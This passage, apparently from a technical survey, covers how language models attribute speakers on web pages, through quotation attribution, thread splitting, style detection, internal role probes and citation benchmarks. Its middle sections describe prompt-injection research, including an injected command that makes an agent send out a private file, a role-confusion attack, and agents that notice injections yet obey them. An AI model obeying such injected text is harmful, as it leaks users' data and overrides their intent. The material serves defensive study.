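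The chain of speakers ends with the engineer whether the quotation is direct or indirect, so the provenance of an indirect quotation has to record that the reporter chose the words. Otherwise a model could put the reporter's paraphrase in quotation marks, as if the engineer had said those exact words.

If span 4 is a direct quotation with the engineer's name beside it, it is the type that these systems almost always attribute correctly. The sponsored paragraph below it is riskier, because it might open with a satisfied customer's words in quotation marks, without a name. In a novel, an unintroduced quotation usually belongs to someone in the current conversation. A system that learned this pattern from novels could attribute the advertisement to the engineer, the last speaker on the page.

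### Naming an author from memory

When a text quotes someone without mentioning the speaker, a language model can only identify the speaker from memory. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this and whether they do it equally well for different groups of authors.

Models recognise famous authors more often, so a simple comparison between groups would partly measure fame. Berman and colleagues therefore matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. They built two datasets:

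- One has 7,964 quotations from 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men.
- The other has 7,656 quotations from 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

They gave the quotations to 11 models with two prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked for the author. In the indirect prompt, they asked for a short summary of the context in which the quotation was written, which could mention the author or not.

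With the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for only about a quarter of the quotations in the first dataset, and several other models did so for fewer than a tenth. GPT-5.1 and Claude were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. In the second dataset, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian or Latino authors.

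With the indirect prompt, models also left out White men less often than others. Berman and colleagues then repeated this test with a prompt that included the answer among five quotations, each with its author's name. The table shows how often, in percent, three of the models failed to credit the author. In the rows marked "no", a failure is a response without any author's name, and in the rows marked "yes", it is a response without the right author's name.

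| Model | Author's name in the prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 47.1 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 54.4 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 29.1 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 15.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 25.6 |

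The rows marked "yes" are closer to reading a web page, where the speaker's name is usually somewhere in the text. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the differences in this dataset nearly disappear when the prompt includes the name. But in the second dataset, even with the right name in the prompt, GPT-5.1 failed to credit 12.1% of quotations from Asian authors and 4.2% of those from White authors.

Berman and colleagues take the difference between groups as their evidence of bias. They don't treat an omitted name as an error in itself, since a summary of the context doesn't have to include one. The matching equalises how often authors' names appear online, but not how often a particular quotation appears next to its author's name. Such differences in the training data could explain some of the gap in the rows marked "no", but not a gap that remains when the prompt contains the answer.

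The extractor should keep the names on the example page. If it deletes the engineer's name, the model has to rely on memory, which is poor even for published authors and useless for a local engineer.

### Splitting a thread into comments

In a comment thread, the first problem is finding where one person's text stops and the next person's begins. Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles, are a good example because their text is loosely formatted. Editors are supposed to sign their comments with a username and a time, and indent replies with colons, but they often forget. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) turned Talk pages in five languages into a dataset of separate comments with known authors.

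A program first splits each thread at the signatures. If an editor forgot to sign, this merges that editor's comment with the next person's. Fucci and colleagues then give a language model both the split thread and the original text, with instructions to correct the split:

- If an entry contains comments by several people, separate them only if it is clear who the people are and where each comment starts.
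- If an editor added a sentence after signing, attach it to that editor's comment and not to the following one.
- Remove leftover signatures, but otherwise keep the wording exactly as it is.
- If the authors or the boundaries remain uncertain, return an empty result, which removes the whole thread from the dataset.

Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that some misattributed comments remain. They checked a sample of the editors' profiles by hand, but that check didn't cover the boundaries between comments. The threads that were kept are short, averaging between three and four comments, usually with only two participants. They are probably easier than the ones the model discarded.

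Someone building a dataset can discard a confusing thread, but an agent that needs the date of the bridge's reopening should keep the text and mark the speaker as unknown. Suppose an extractor has removed both account names from the example page, leaving Dana's quotation, Dana's objection, and then "I wrote this article, the date is 14 May." The wording doesn't prove that a second person wrote the last sentence. It could be the reporter's correction of the article, or even the end of Dana's comment. Its chain should therefore be (site, unknown), and a cautious system would give Dana's words the same chain.

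### Keeping track of people in a conversation

Models can mix up the participants in a conversation even when every message has a name on it. In *CL-bench Life*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, notes and activity logs. A model solved a task only if its answer met every item on a checklist, which averaged 13 items. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks.

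That score understates how well the models did, because a single missed item fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the items on about 77% of the tasks. The tests date from April 2026, and current models may well do better.

For the tasks on group chats and meeting transcripts, Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds. All four can occur on the example page:

| Kind of error | Definition | On the example page |
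|---|---|---|
| Role confusion | Mistaking who has authority or responsibility | Treating the writer of span 7 as the reporter |
| Speaker attribution | Crediting a statement to the wrong person | Crediting Dana with the date Dana disputes |
| Alias coreference | Missing that two names refer to one person | Missing that "the reporter" and the name in the byline are the same person |
| Stale information | Using a fact that someone later corrected | Answering "12 May" after a real correction |

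Role confusion was the most common of the four kinds of error. In one example, three colleagues answered questions together in a Slack channel. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the channel's creator, who had also written its rules, as the boss, although another colleague made the final decisions. Speaker-attribution errors were also frequent, particularly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy3-preview. The other two kinds were less common.

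This ranking suggests that correct names on messages aren't enough. In the Slack example, the model apparently tracked who had said what but still misjudged what position each person held. A model could likewise correctly identify the account that posted span 7 and still give the span the authority of the *Gazette*'s reporter.

The error analysis didn't cover forum threads and comment sections, which are a separate category in CL-bench Life. The ten models solved an average of about 13% of the tasks in that category, compared with 22% for group chats and meetings. This is weak evidence that public threads are harder to follow, because each category has only 45 sets of material and the tasks require much more than attribution.

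### Which comment a reply answers

A reply often makes sense only together with the comment it answers. "That's wrong" could refer to any earlier statement. On many sites, nesting shows which comment a reply answers, but Wiki-Talkie puts all comments in a flat list ordered by time, and text extractors often remove nesting where it exists.

Ravi, David and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*, studied the same problem in transcripts of spoken group work. They wrote a guide for linking each contribution to the earlier one it answers or extends. The annotator starts with the previous utterance and works backwards until they find one that fits. If two fit equally well, the annotator chooses the closer one. Brief sounds of agreement such as "yeah" don't interrupt the previous speaker's line of thought, and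 addressing someone by name doesn't prove that a speaker is answering that person.

With these rules, three researchers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on a transcript of 200 utterances. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Earlier researchers who threaded the same conversation had agreed on between 15% and 87% of it, so much of the difficulty seems to come from unclear definitions. However, the three had first spent several rounds refining the guide together.

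Ravi and colleagues also found that a language model more accurately labelled the moves in a conversation, such as questions that invite others to speak, when it received the links between utterances. A harness that removes nesting may therefore make a thread harder to understand even if it keeps every name.

The rules give a sensible result for span 7. The previous comment is Dana's and is about the date, and the reply supplies a date, so the reply answers Dana. But the rules assume that the text follows the order in which people spoke. In these transcripts, linked utterances were usually adjacent or nearly so, and never more than 13 turns apart. The label "Top comment" on the example page suggests that the site sorts comments by popularity. If such a site also shows replies without nesting, the nearest earlier comment may be unrelated to the reply.

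### Detecting a change of author from style

If a text has neither names nor visible boundaries, the remaining clue is writing style. PAN, a series of workshops with competitions on authorship, has included tasks on documents with several authors since 2016. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the task has changed. At first, entrants had to group the passages of a document by author. The results were poor, according to *Team "better_call_claude"* (2025), a paper by a later entrant. In 2017 the organisers asked only where the style changed. That was still too hard, so in 2018 they asked only whether a document had more than one author.

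Systems have since improved enough for the organisers to ask again where the changes occur, first between paragraphs and now between sentences. The task still doesn't include naming anyone, or recognising that the author of the first passage also wrote the third.

The newest scores are from October 2026. In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) use two language models, DeBERTa and a version of Mistral, to turn each sentence into a vector. They trained the Mistral model on texts by many people so that texts by the same author get similar vectors. For two neighbouring sentences with vectors *a* and *b*, a small neural network takes *a*, *b* and |*a* − *b*| and estimates the probability that the author changes between the sentences.

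The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "change" and "no change". A system that always answers "no change" gets at most 0.5.

| System | 2025 easy | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 easy | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN's baseline | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.442 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.661 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
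| DeBERTa alone | 0.958 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| DeBERTa and Mistral, with neighbouring sentences | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

In the easy documents, the topic changes along with the author, so the perfect score for 2026 doesn't show that a system can recognise style. The medium and hard documents stay on one topic, as comments under a news article tend to do.

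The 2025 documents consist of Reddit comments, so that test is the closest of these to a comment section. But Sung and colleagues suspect that systems did well on it partly by learning which words tend to appear where one comment ends and another begins. The 2026 documents come from fan fiction, and scores fell on the medium and hard levels even though there was much more training data. Even these lower scores are probably too high, because Sung and colleagues chose each system's final version and decision threshold using the same documents they report scores on.

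Style is weak evidence in short comments because a single sentence offers few choices that distinguish one writer from another. Sung and colleagues try to compensate by including up to seven sentences on each side of a possible boundary between writers. This raised the Mistral model's score on the 2026 medium documents from 0.682 to 0.707. The extra sentences on each side help only if they are by the same writer as the sentence next to the boundary. Span 7 is a single nine-word sentence, with nothing after it by the same writer. On the other side of the boundary, the extra sentences would mix Dana's objection with the reporter's sentence that Dana quotes.

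A system could also test the claim that the reporter wrote span 7 by comparing the span with the article. Suppose the claim has a 30% chance of being true before the comparison, and a reply this short resembles the article twice as often when the reporter wrote it as when someone else did. A resemblance then raises the chance to (0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7), or about 46%. Even that increase is justified only if no editor rewrote the article and the commenter didn't imitate it. Language models also use style internally as a clue to where text came from, and this calculation is a reason to be wary of that clue.

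### From novels and transcripts to web pages

An accuracy of 94.5% on novels is not an estimate of accuracy on web pages, even for text that looks similar. A novelist writes all the characters' lines and wants readers to know who is speaking, whereas the people who write parts of a web page don't coordinate, and some of them benefit from confusion about who wrote what. The transcripts that Ravi and colleagues used already labeled every utterance with the correct speaker, and PAN's documents come from authors who weren't pretending to be each other.

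The methods can be adapted. In joint scoring, comments could replace quotations, and bylines or account names could replace mentions. The model would then choose speakers for all the spans on a page together. It would also need an "unknown" option, which the version for novels lacks. On PDNC, about 2% of quotations had no usable mention of the true speaker within 2,000 tokens, and the system got these wrong because it always had to pick someone. The share without a usable mention would be far higher on pages where an extractor has deleted the bylines and account names.

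Searching the page for the words that Dana quotes in span 6 is much simpler than any of these methods and works better. The search finds the same words in span 3. An exact match of a whole sentence is strong evidence of copying, whether or not the sentence has a distinctive style. The search also reveals misquotation. If Dana had written "The bridge reopens on 21 May" in quotation marks, the search would find a near match with a different date. The chain would stay the same, but the provenance should record that the dates differ. The search fails if the site has since edited the article, or if Dana paraphrased it.

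Methods based on wording can do the most harm on span 7. Coreference resolution has to determine whom "I" refers to, and the sentence identifies that person as the writer of the article. If the byline is in the text, a system that works well on novels will link "I" to the reporter's name, which would normally be right in a novel. A system for web pages should instead resolve "I" to the account that posted the comment, and keep the reporter's name only as a claimed identity.

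## How models represent the source of text internally

A model can judge where text came from by its role tag or by its writing style. Anyone who writes part of a web page controls the style of that part. Ye and colleagues examined the internal representations of several models to find out whether the tag or the style matters more.

### What a role probe measures

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a token from its hidden state. If the probe succeeds on new text, the hidden states contain information about that property, although the model may not use it.

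Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe of roles. Text in user tags tends to sound like questions, and text in reasoning tags tends to sound like analysis. A probe could learn to recognise these styles and get nearly every role right without learning anything about the tags. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the text the same and varied only the tags:

1. They took 250 passages from public collections of web text, which contain no conversations with a model.
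2. They wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave 1,250 sequences. They also added random filler so that a passage's position didn't reveal its role.
3. They ran the model on every sequence and saved the hidden states of the passage's tokens, but not those of the tags.
4. They trained a probe to predict from each hidden state which tags surrounded the token.

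For a hidden state *h*, the probe gives each role *r* the probability

*P*(*r* | *h*) = e^(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / (sum of e^(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ) over all roles *s*),

where the weights *w*ᵣ and the constant *b*ᵣ are what the probe learns for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and name the others in the same way. Since the copies of a passage differ only in their tags, the probe can learn only the effect of the tags.

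The method needs a model whose hidden states separate the roles linearly. Ye and colleagues found this separation between user and assistant text in every model they tried, but less often for reasoning. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) also found large differences between models. Of the 25 it compared, 12 had no internal marker that distinguished their own messages from the user's and the system's.

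### When style and tags disagree

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which included the written reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. In the user-tagged version, the reasoning text had a Userness of only 2%.

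One conversation could be unusual, so they also tested 200 conversations on four models, this time wrapping each conversation in tool tags. This is closer to reading a web page, where text that sounds like a user wrote it arrives from a tool. The table shows the average scores for text that users wrote.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
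| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, a much smaller effect than that of style. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that text imitating a role gets that role's internal representation and, with it, the role's authority.

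The probe's results don't quite establish the paper's conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations. The probe was trained on passages with no conversational style, so its training did not require it to separate the effect of a tag from that of style. The results show that the two effects overlap in the direction the probe measures. The model could still store the tag in another direction, and a probe trained on text with every combination of style and tag might find it there.

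Models' behaviour suggests that they retain at least some of this information. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. They compared how often a model followed an instruction in the system message with how often it followed the same instruction when both instructions were in the user's message. Using the system message raised this rate by 20 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and 45 for Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it by 29 for Llama-3.1-8B. The tag therefore affects what some models do, at least when neither instruction imitates another role.

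### From readings to behaviour

If role confusion matters for safety, a model should obey injected text more often when the text has high Userness. Ye and colleagues tested this with an agent running gpt-oss-20b, which had to summarise a web page containing an injected command to send out a private file. They made 1,000 attempts with the same command, varying only the text around it, and sorted the attempts by the command's Userness, measured before the agent generated anything. The theft succeeded in 2% of the attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest.

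Some of the surrounding texts claimed that the command came from the user, and these might have been more persuasive. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that controlled for the claimed role. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01, so a ten-percentage-point increase in userness multiplied the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8.

Ye and colleagues also built an attack that exploits role confusion, which succeeded about 60% of the time against six models. Rewording the attack text in a plainer style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. It also lowered the text's average probability of being reasoning, measured on gpt-oss-20b, from 79% to 29%. By June 2026, leading closed models mostly resisted this attack. Ye and colleagues think these models learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including their own reasoning,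 rather than becoming better at perceiving roles.

### Does role confusion cause the failures?

The rewording experiment is good evidence that style affects obedience, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing the role the model represents. Style might instead affect the representation and the behaviour separately, in which case the probe would predict attacks without measuring their cause.

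Mogford tried to decide between these explanations by changing gpt-oss-20b's hidden states directly. He first reproduced the main results in direction, though not in exact size, and then ran two experiments on 16 harmful requests:

- In the steering experiment, he added the probe's reasoning direction to the hidden states without changing the text. The success rate barely moved. But it also barely moved when he added a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from failed ones, so the method may have been too weak to show anything.
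- In the patching experiment, he replaced the hidden states of the original attack text with those of the reworded text. Success fell from 75% to 25%. Random changes of the same size reduced it just as much, so the fall can't be credited to the role.

Mogford found two hints that the probe doesn't measure the cause. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded texts lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe no longer predicted success well among texts of the same style. Neither hint is strong, since they come from 16 requests and one model.

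Charles Ye replied to Mogford that the case for causation doesn't require steering. In the data-theft experiment, the command is fixed and only its surroundings vary. Any other explanation of the results would need a factor that responds to real role tags, responds to false claims about the role, and influences obedience. Ye thinks any factor that does all three would be the perceived role or a part of it. This argument works only if the surroundings affect obedience solely through the perceived role. They could also make the command look more like a quotation or more like an order, which might affect obedience independently. Ye accepts that other explanations are harder to rule out in the rewording experiment, because rewording changes many things at once.

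A failed steering experiment is also less informative than it seems, because the direction that best predicts an outcome may be a poor one for changing it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted with 97% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow. But on four of their conflicts, steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13% to 16%. Steering with the average of four other probe directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%.

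### Shortcuts in place of roles

Training may teach a model to behave correctly without teaching it to distinguish roles. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which system instructions outrank the user's. Their test prompts contained a system rule to refuse certain requests, plus a sentence that cancelled the rule. This sentence was in the user's message in some prompts and in the system message in others. A model that distinguishes roles should treat the two cases differently, but the trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking, although the model would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark with attacks only in the user's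 message.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on harmless examples to see what it learned. It picked up two shortcuts:

- **Type of task.** The model treated certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers stayed largely the same.
- **Distance from the start.** After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model treated the earliest text as the system's. A few general sentences before the main instruction cut its success in one test from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers that the model receives with the tokens had a similar effect.

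The role probes show the same dependence on position. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens from the start. On gpt-oss-20b, the probes assigned this message an average probability of about 5% of being system text, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%.

A model trained to attribute parts of web pages could take similar shortcuts. If comments always came last in its training pages, it might learn that readers write the text near the end of a page. It would then attribute the republication notice in span 2 to a reader whenever a site put that notice at the bottom. Swapping the positions of the notice and a comment would reveal the mistake.

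### Recognising an attack and obeying it

A rival explanation of prompt injection is that models detect the injected text but fail to act on it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. They tested eight models, the largest being Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. On attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were not in the training data for the probes, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen tool result with an injection than to a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

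The agents often obeyed the injected instructions anyway, which Dong and colleagues call a "knowledge–action gap". They examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model mentioned the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action.

This finding shows that misperceiving the source can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't refute role confusion, because a model could represent a passage as both suspicious and the user's request. It also doesn't show that models represent who wrote a passage, because Dong and colleagues' probe detects injections, and Dana's ordinary comment doesn't contain one.

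In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared several internal signals in two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran 2,000 attacks on each model and measured how well each signal separated successful and failed attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives the AUROC for four of these signals.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
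|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| A probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe responded more to successful attacks than to failed ones, as role confusion predicts, though the difference on Gemma was small. The attention measure did better. It is closer to the behaviour itself because it records how much the model draws on the user's task just before it answers. The probe for detecting injections worked best on failed attacks, perhaps because obvious attacks are easier to recognise and to refuse.

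These results support role confusion only indirectly. Gupta and Tembey measured how much the injected text resembled system text, while Ye and colleagues' data-theft experiment measured how much it resembled user text. The attacks also differed in wording and length. Of the 569 attacks that succeeded on Gemma, 234 were strengthened versions of failed ones, and the changes themselves could have raised the role probe's score.

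### What a probe for authors would need

All eight spans of the example page have the tool role, so even a model that perceived roles perfectly couldn't use them to tell the speakers apart. If the model judges roles by style, the speakers may look different, but for the wrong reasons. Dana's informal comment might have a higher Userness than the reporter's sentence, for example, although neither comes from the user. Nobody has tested this, because Ye and colleagues' probes cover five conversation roles, not the authors within a document.

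The closest research concerns characters that a model plays or writes about. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that a role-played persona keeps the internal features the model associates with its usual assistant, while a character in a story lacks them. This suggests that models represent more kinds of speaker than the five roles, but the model generated all the characters' words.

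A probe for authors could follow the same principle as the role probes, keeping the words fixed and changing the attribution. The sentence "The bridge reopens on 12 May" would appear under the reporter's byline on one training page, in Dana's comment on another and in a sponsored box on a third. Every sentence would appear equally often with every kind of speaker, so that topic and style did not predict the speaker. Topic needs particular care because, as *SPARC* (2026), a study of recognising people from transcripts of their speech, notes, attribution models tend to confuse what someone says with who is saying it.

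The five roles are the same in every conversation, but Dana may appear on only one page, so a probe can't have a fixed class for each author. It could instead estimate whether two spans have the same speaker:

*P*(same speaker) = *σ*(*h*ᵢᵀ *W* *h*ⱼ + *b*).

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the average hidden states of the two spans, the table of weights *W* and the constant *b* are learned from many pages, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The test pages should have names and layouts that don't appear in the training pages. A second probe of the same form could link a span to a name on the page. For Dana's quotation of the reporter, it would have to identify both Dana, who presents the words, and the reporter, whose words they are.

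Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden states of a comment can't contain a name that appears only after it. On Wikipedia's Talk pages, signatures follow the comments, so a probe would have to read the hidden states at the signature or later to find the commenter's name.

A high score would mean little without a baseline, because neighbouring passages often have the same author, and a program given only the distance between two spans could do well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared their 97% result with a baseline that used only the type of conflict and the format of the prompt, which scored 80%.

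Once the probe worked on neutral text, researchers could test it on text whose style and markup indicate different authors, for instance a paragraph in the reporter's style under Dana's name. If the probe linked the paragraph to the reporter, the model would be confusing authors in the same way that Ye and colleagues found models confuse roles. To find out whether the model uses this representation, researchers would have to change the representation directly and see whether the model's answer changes when a user asks who wrote the paragraph.

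## Testing attribution across a whole page

To attribute the example page correctly, a system has to find where each span begins and ends, name the speaker, follow a quotation inside a comment, recognise an advertisement and doubt the writer of span 7. Existing tests cover most of these abilities, but each test covers only one or two. A system can score well on each test and still do badly on a whole page, because a mistake in finding the spans affects every later step.

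In the table, "nesting" means recording who presents whose words, as when Dana quotes the reporter. "Deception" means that someone wrote part of the test material to mislead the system.

| Type of test | Span boundaries | Speaker identity | Nesting | Paid content | Claimed identity | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Only between content and the rest | No | No | In some datasets, as text to delete | No | No |
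| Element labelling | By page element | A kind of party or a web domain | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Quotation | If the system has to find the quotations | Yes | One level: narrator and character | No | No | No |
| Threads | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes, as links between replies | No | Rarely | No |
| Citation | Sometimes, for the supporting text | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agent security | No | No | No | As a place to put an attack | In a few tests with lookalike accounts | Yes |

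Most quotation tests use novels, but DirectQuote, which Berman and colleagues cite, is a dataset for finding and attributing quotations in news articles. It is closer to span 4 than a novel is, though it covers only the article. Only the agent security tests are built around deception, and they don't score whether the system identified the speaker.

### The missing dataset

No public dataset appears to label every speaker on live web pages, though a few come close. *Babbar26 main x genre* (2026) provides real pages with a genre label and marks the main and "noise" regions in each page's DOM, but a main region can contain text by many people. Iqbal released 1,091 real pages, captured with their third-party content, as a benchmark for attacks on agents. INTACT's records for such pages separate the site from outside companies but credit readers' comments to the site. Zverev and colleagues built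 28 test websites with a label for every element, but the sites are invented.

The Babbar26 documentation suggests two reasons why nobody has filled the gap. Forum threads and reviews can contain personal data, so the dataset's creators did not annotate personal information. They also don't own the pages, so they share the HTML only with academic researchers who request it, though the annotations have an open licence for non-commercial use. Both problems would be more severe for a dataset of speakers, because its labels would identify people. Labels such as "commenter 1" could reduce the first problem and are enough to test whether a system keeps the speakers apart, but the words of a public comment would still make its author easy to find.

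### Why attack success is an indirect measure

A web agent's security score is usually the share of injected instructions it carries out. This is the right measure for preventing harm but a poor one for attribution, because an attack can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text.

In Villa and Tan's example, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a malicious review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. One part of their defence, Prismata, looks only at the account settings and the user's task, and disables the settings because the task doesn't need them. The attack therefore fails even if the agent's model mistakes the review for a message from the user. Iqbal designed INTACT assuming that an attacker can persuade the model of anything, so INTACT's low rate of successful attacks is due to the code around the model.

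A model may also recognise where a text came from and obey it anyway, much as the agents in Dong and colleagues' study often noticed an injection but didn't resist it. Counting this as an attribution failure would lead developers to look for the wrong fault.

Attack tests also miss mistakes that involve no attack. If a model tells the user, based only on span 7, that the *Gazette*'s reporter has corrected the date to 14 May, it has followed no instruction, so a security benchmark would not count the error. A useful test would therefore ask the model who wrote each passage and record separately what the model does. Iqbal keeps these measurements separate for INTACT, reporting both how well it attributes elements and how often attacks succeed.

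### What citation tests score

Citation tests check whether an answer credits the correct documents or passages, so an answer can get full marks even if it gets the speaker wrong.

A common method uses a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It joins the passages that a sentence cites and scores the sentence 1 if they support it and 0 otherwise. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that this is too crude. A science-fiction script might support a sentence about inertia, for instance, but a physics book would be a better source. They had annotators grade answers from four models in three steps:

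1. Decide whether each statement comes from the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier parts of the answer or the model's own knowledge. The annotators traced 87% of statements to the retrieved passages.
2. Suggest changes to the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible source.
3. Rate the statement's citations from 1 to 5.

The automatic version of CiteEval agrees with these ratings much better than the older method does. For single statements, its correlation with them is 0.73, compared with 0.42 at best for the older method. It also considers credibility, which the older method ignores. But it considers only the credibility of the retrieved passage, and none of its three steps identifies the speakers within that passage.

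Suppose an assistant writes, "According to the article's author, the bridge reopens on 14 May," and cites the example page. The cited text includes the impostor's words, "I wrote this article, the date is 14 May." A program that checks only whether the text supports the sentence could well accept both the date and its attribution to the author, because the impostor's words support both.

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets a user highlight a few words in an answer and returns the words in the source that support them. It first rewrites the highlighted words to make sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers", and then searches for the supporting text. One version prompts a language model to find it, and another compares the model's hidden states for the answer and the source. The score depends on how short the returned text is and whether it supports the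 rewritten statement.

Like LMLineage, LAQuer provides no basis for choosing between the reporter's sentence and Dana's quotation of it. Still, this kind of link would be useful in a system that already had a speaker chain for every span, because the system could find the supporting span and look up its chain. It couldn't do that with a citation to the entire page.

### Misattribution in news answers

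Studies of deployed assistants offer some evidence of how often misattribution reaches users. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, using 14 languages in all. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers on several criteria and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

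Three of the criteria concern attribution:

| Criterion | Answers with significant issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% of all answers | Perplexity credited a description of Viktor Orbán's rule to the German programme Tagesschau, but the cited page doesn't contain it |
| Direct quotations | 12% of the 1,053 answers that had any | Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement about pay cuts and kept the quotation marks |
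| Opinion and fact | 6% of all answers | Copilot presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact |

The sourcing figure is the least informative about speakers. It includes answers with no sources, and Gemini dominates it, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together. The wording of the questions may also have raised the figure. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and 54% of Gemini's answers contained phrases such as "according to CBC News" with a link to another outlet or no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have followed the request only in its wording.

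The figure for quotations comes closest to measuring speaker accuracy, but it includes both wrong wording and wrong speakers. For example, ChatGPT attributed a quotation from the Ukrainian minister Yulia Svyrydenko to President Zelensky, although the page it cited named the minister. The study doesn't report how many of the faulty quotations named the wrong speaker, so 12% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these answers with a serious error about who was speaking.

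In the third kind of error, the model leaves out the speaker. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools answering questions about documents for journalists, calls this "attribution drift". The model presents a concern that a news article attributes to someone as its own assertion, so readers can no longer judge whether the person who raised it is trustworthy. A test should count this error separately from naming the wrong person, as *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for grading summaries of conversations, does. It has one category for swapped speakers and another for summaries whose narrator assumes that everything the speakers said is true.

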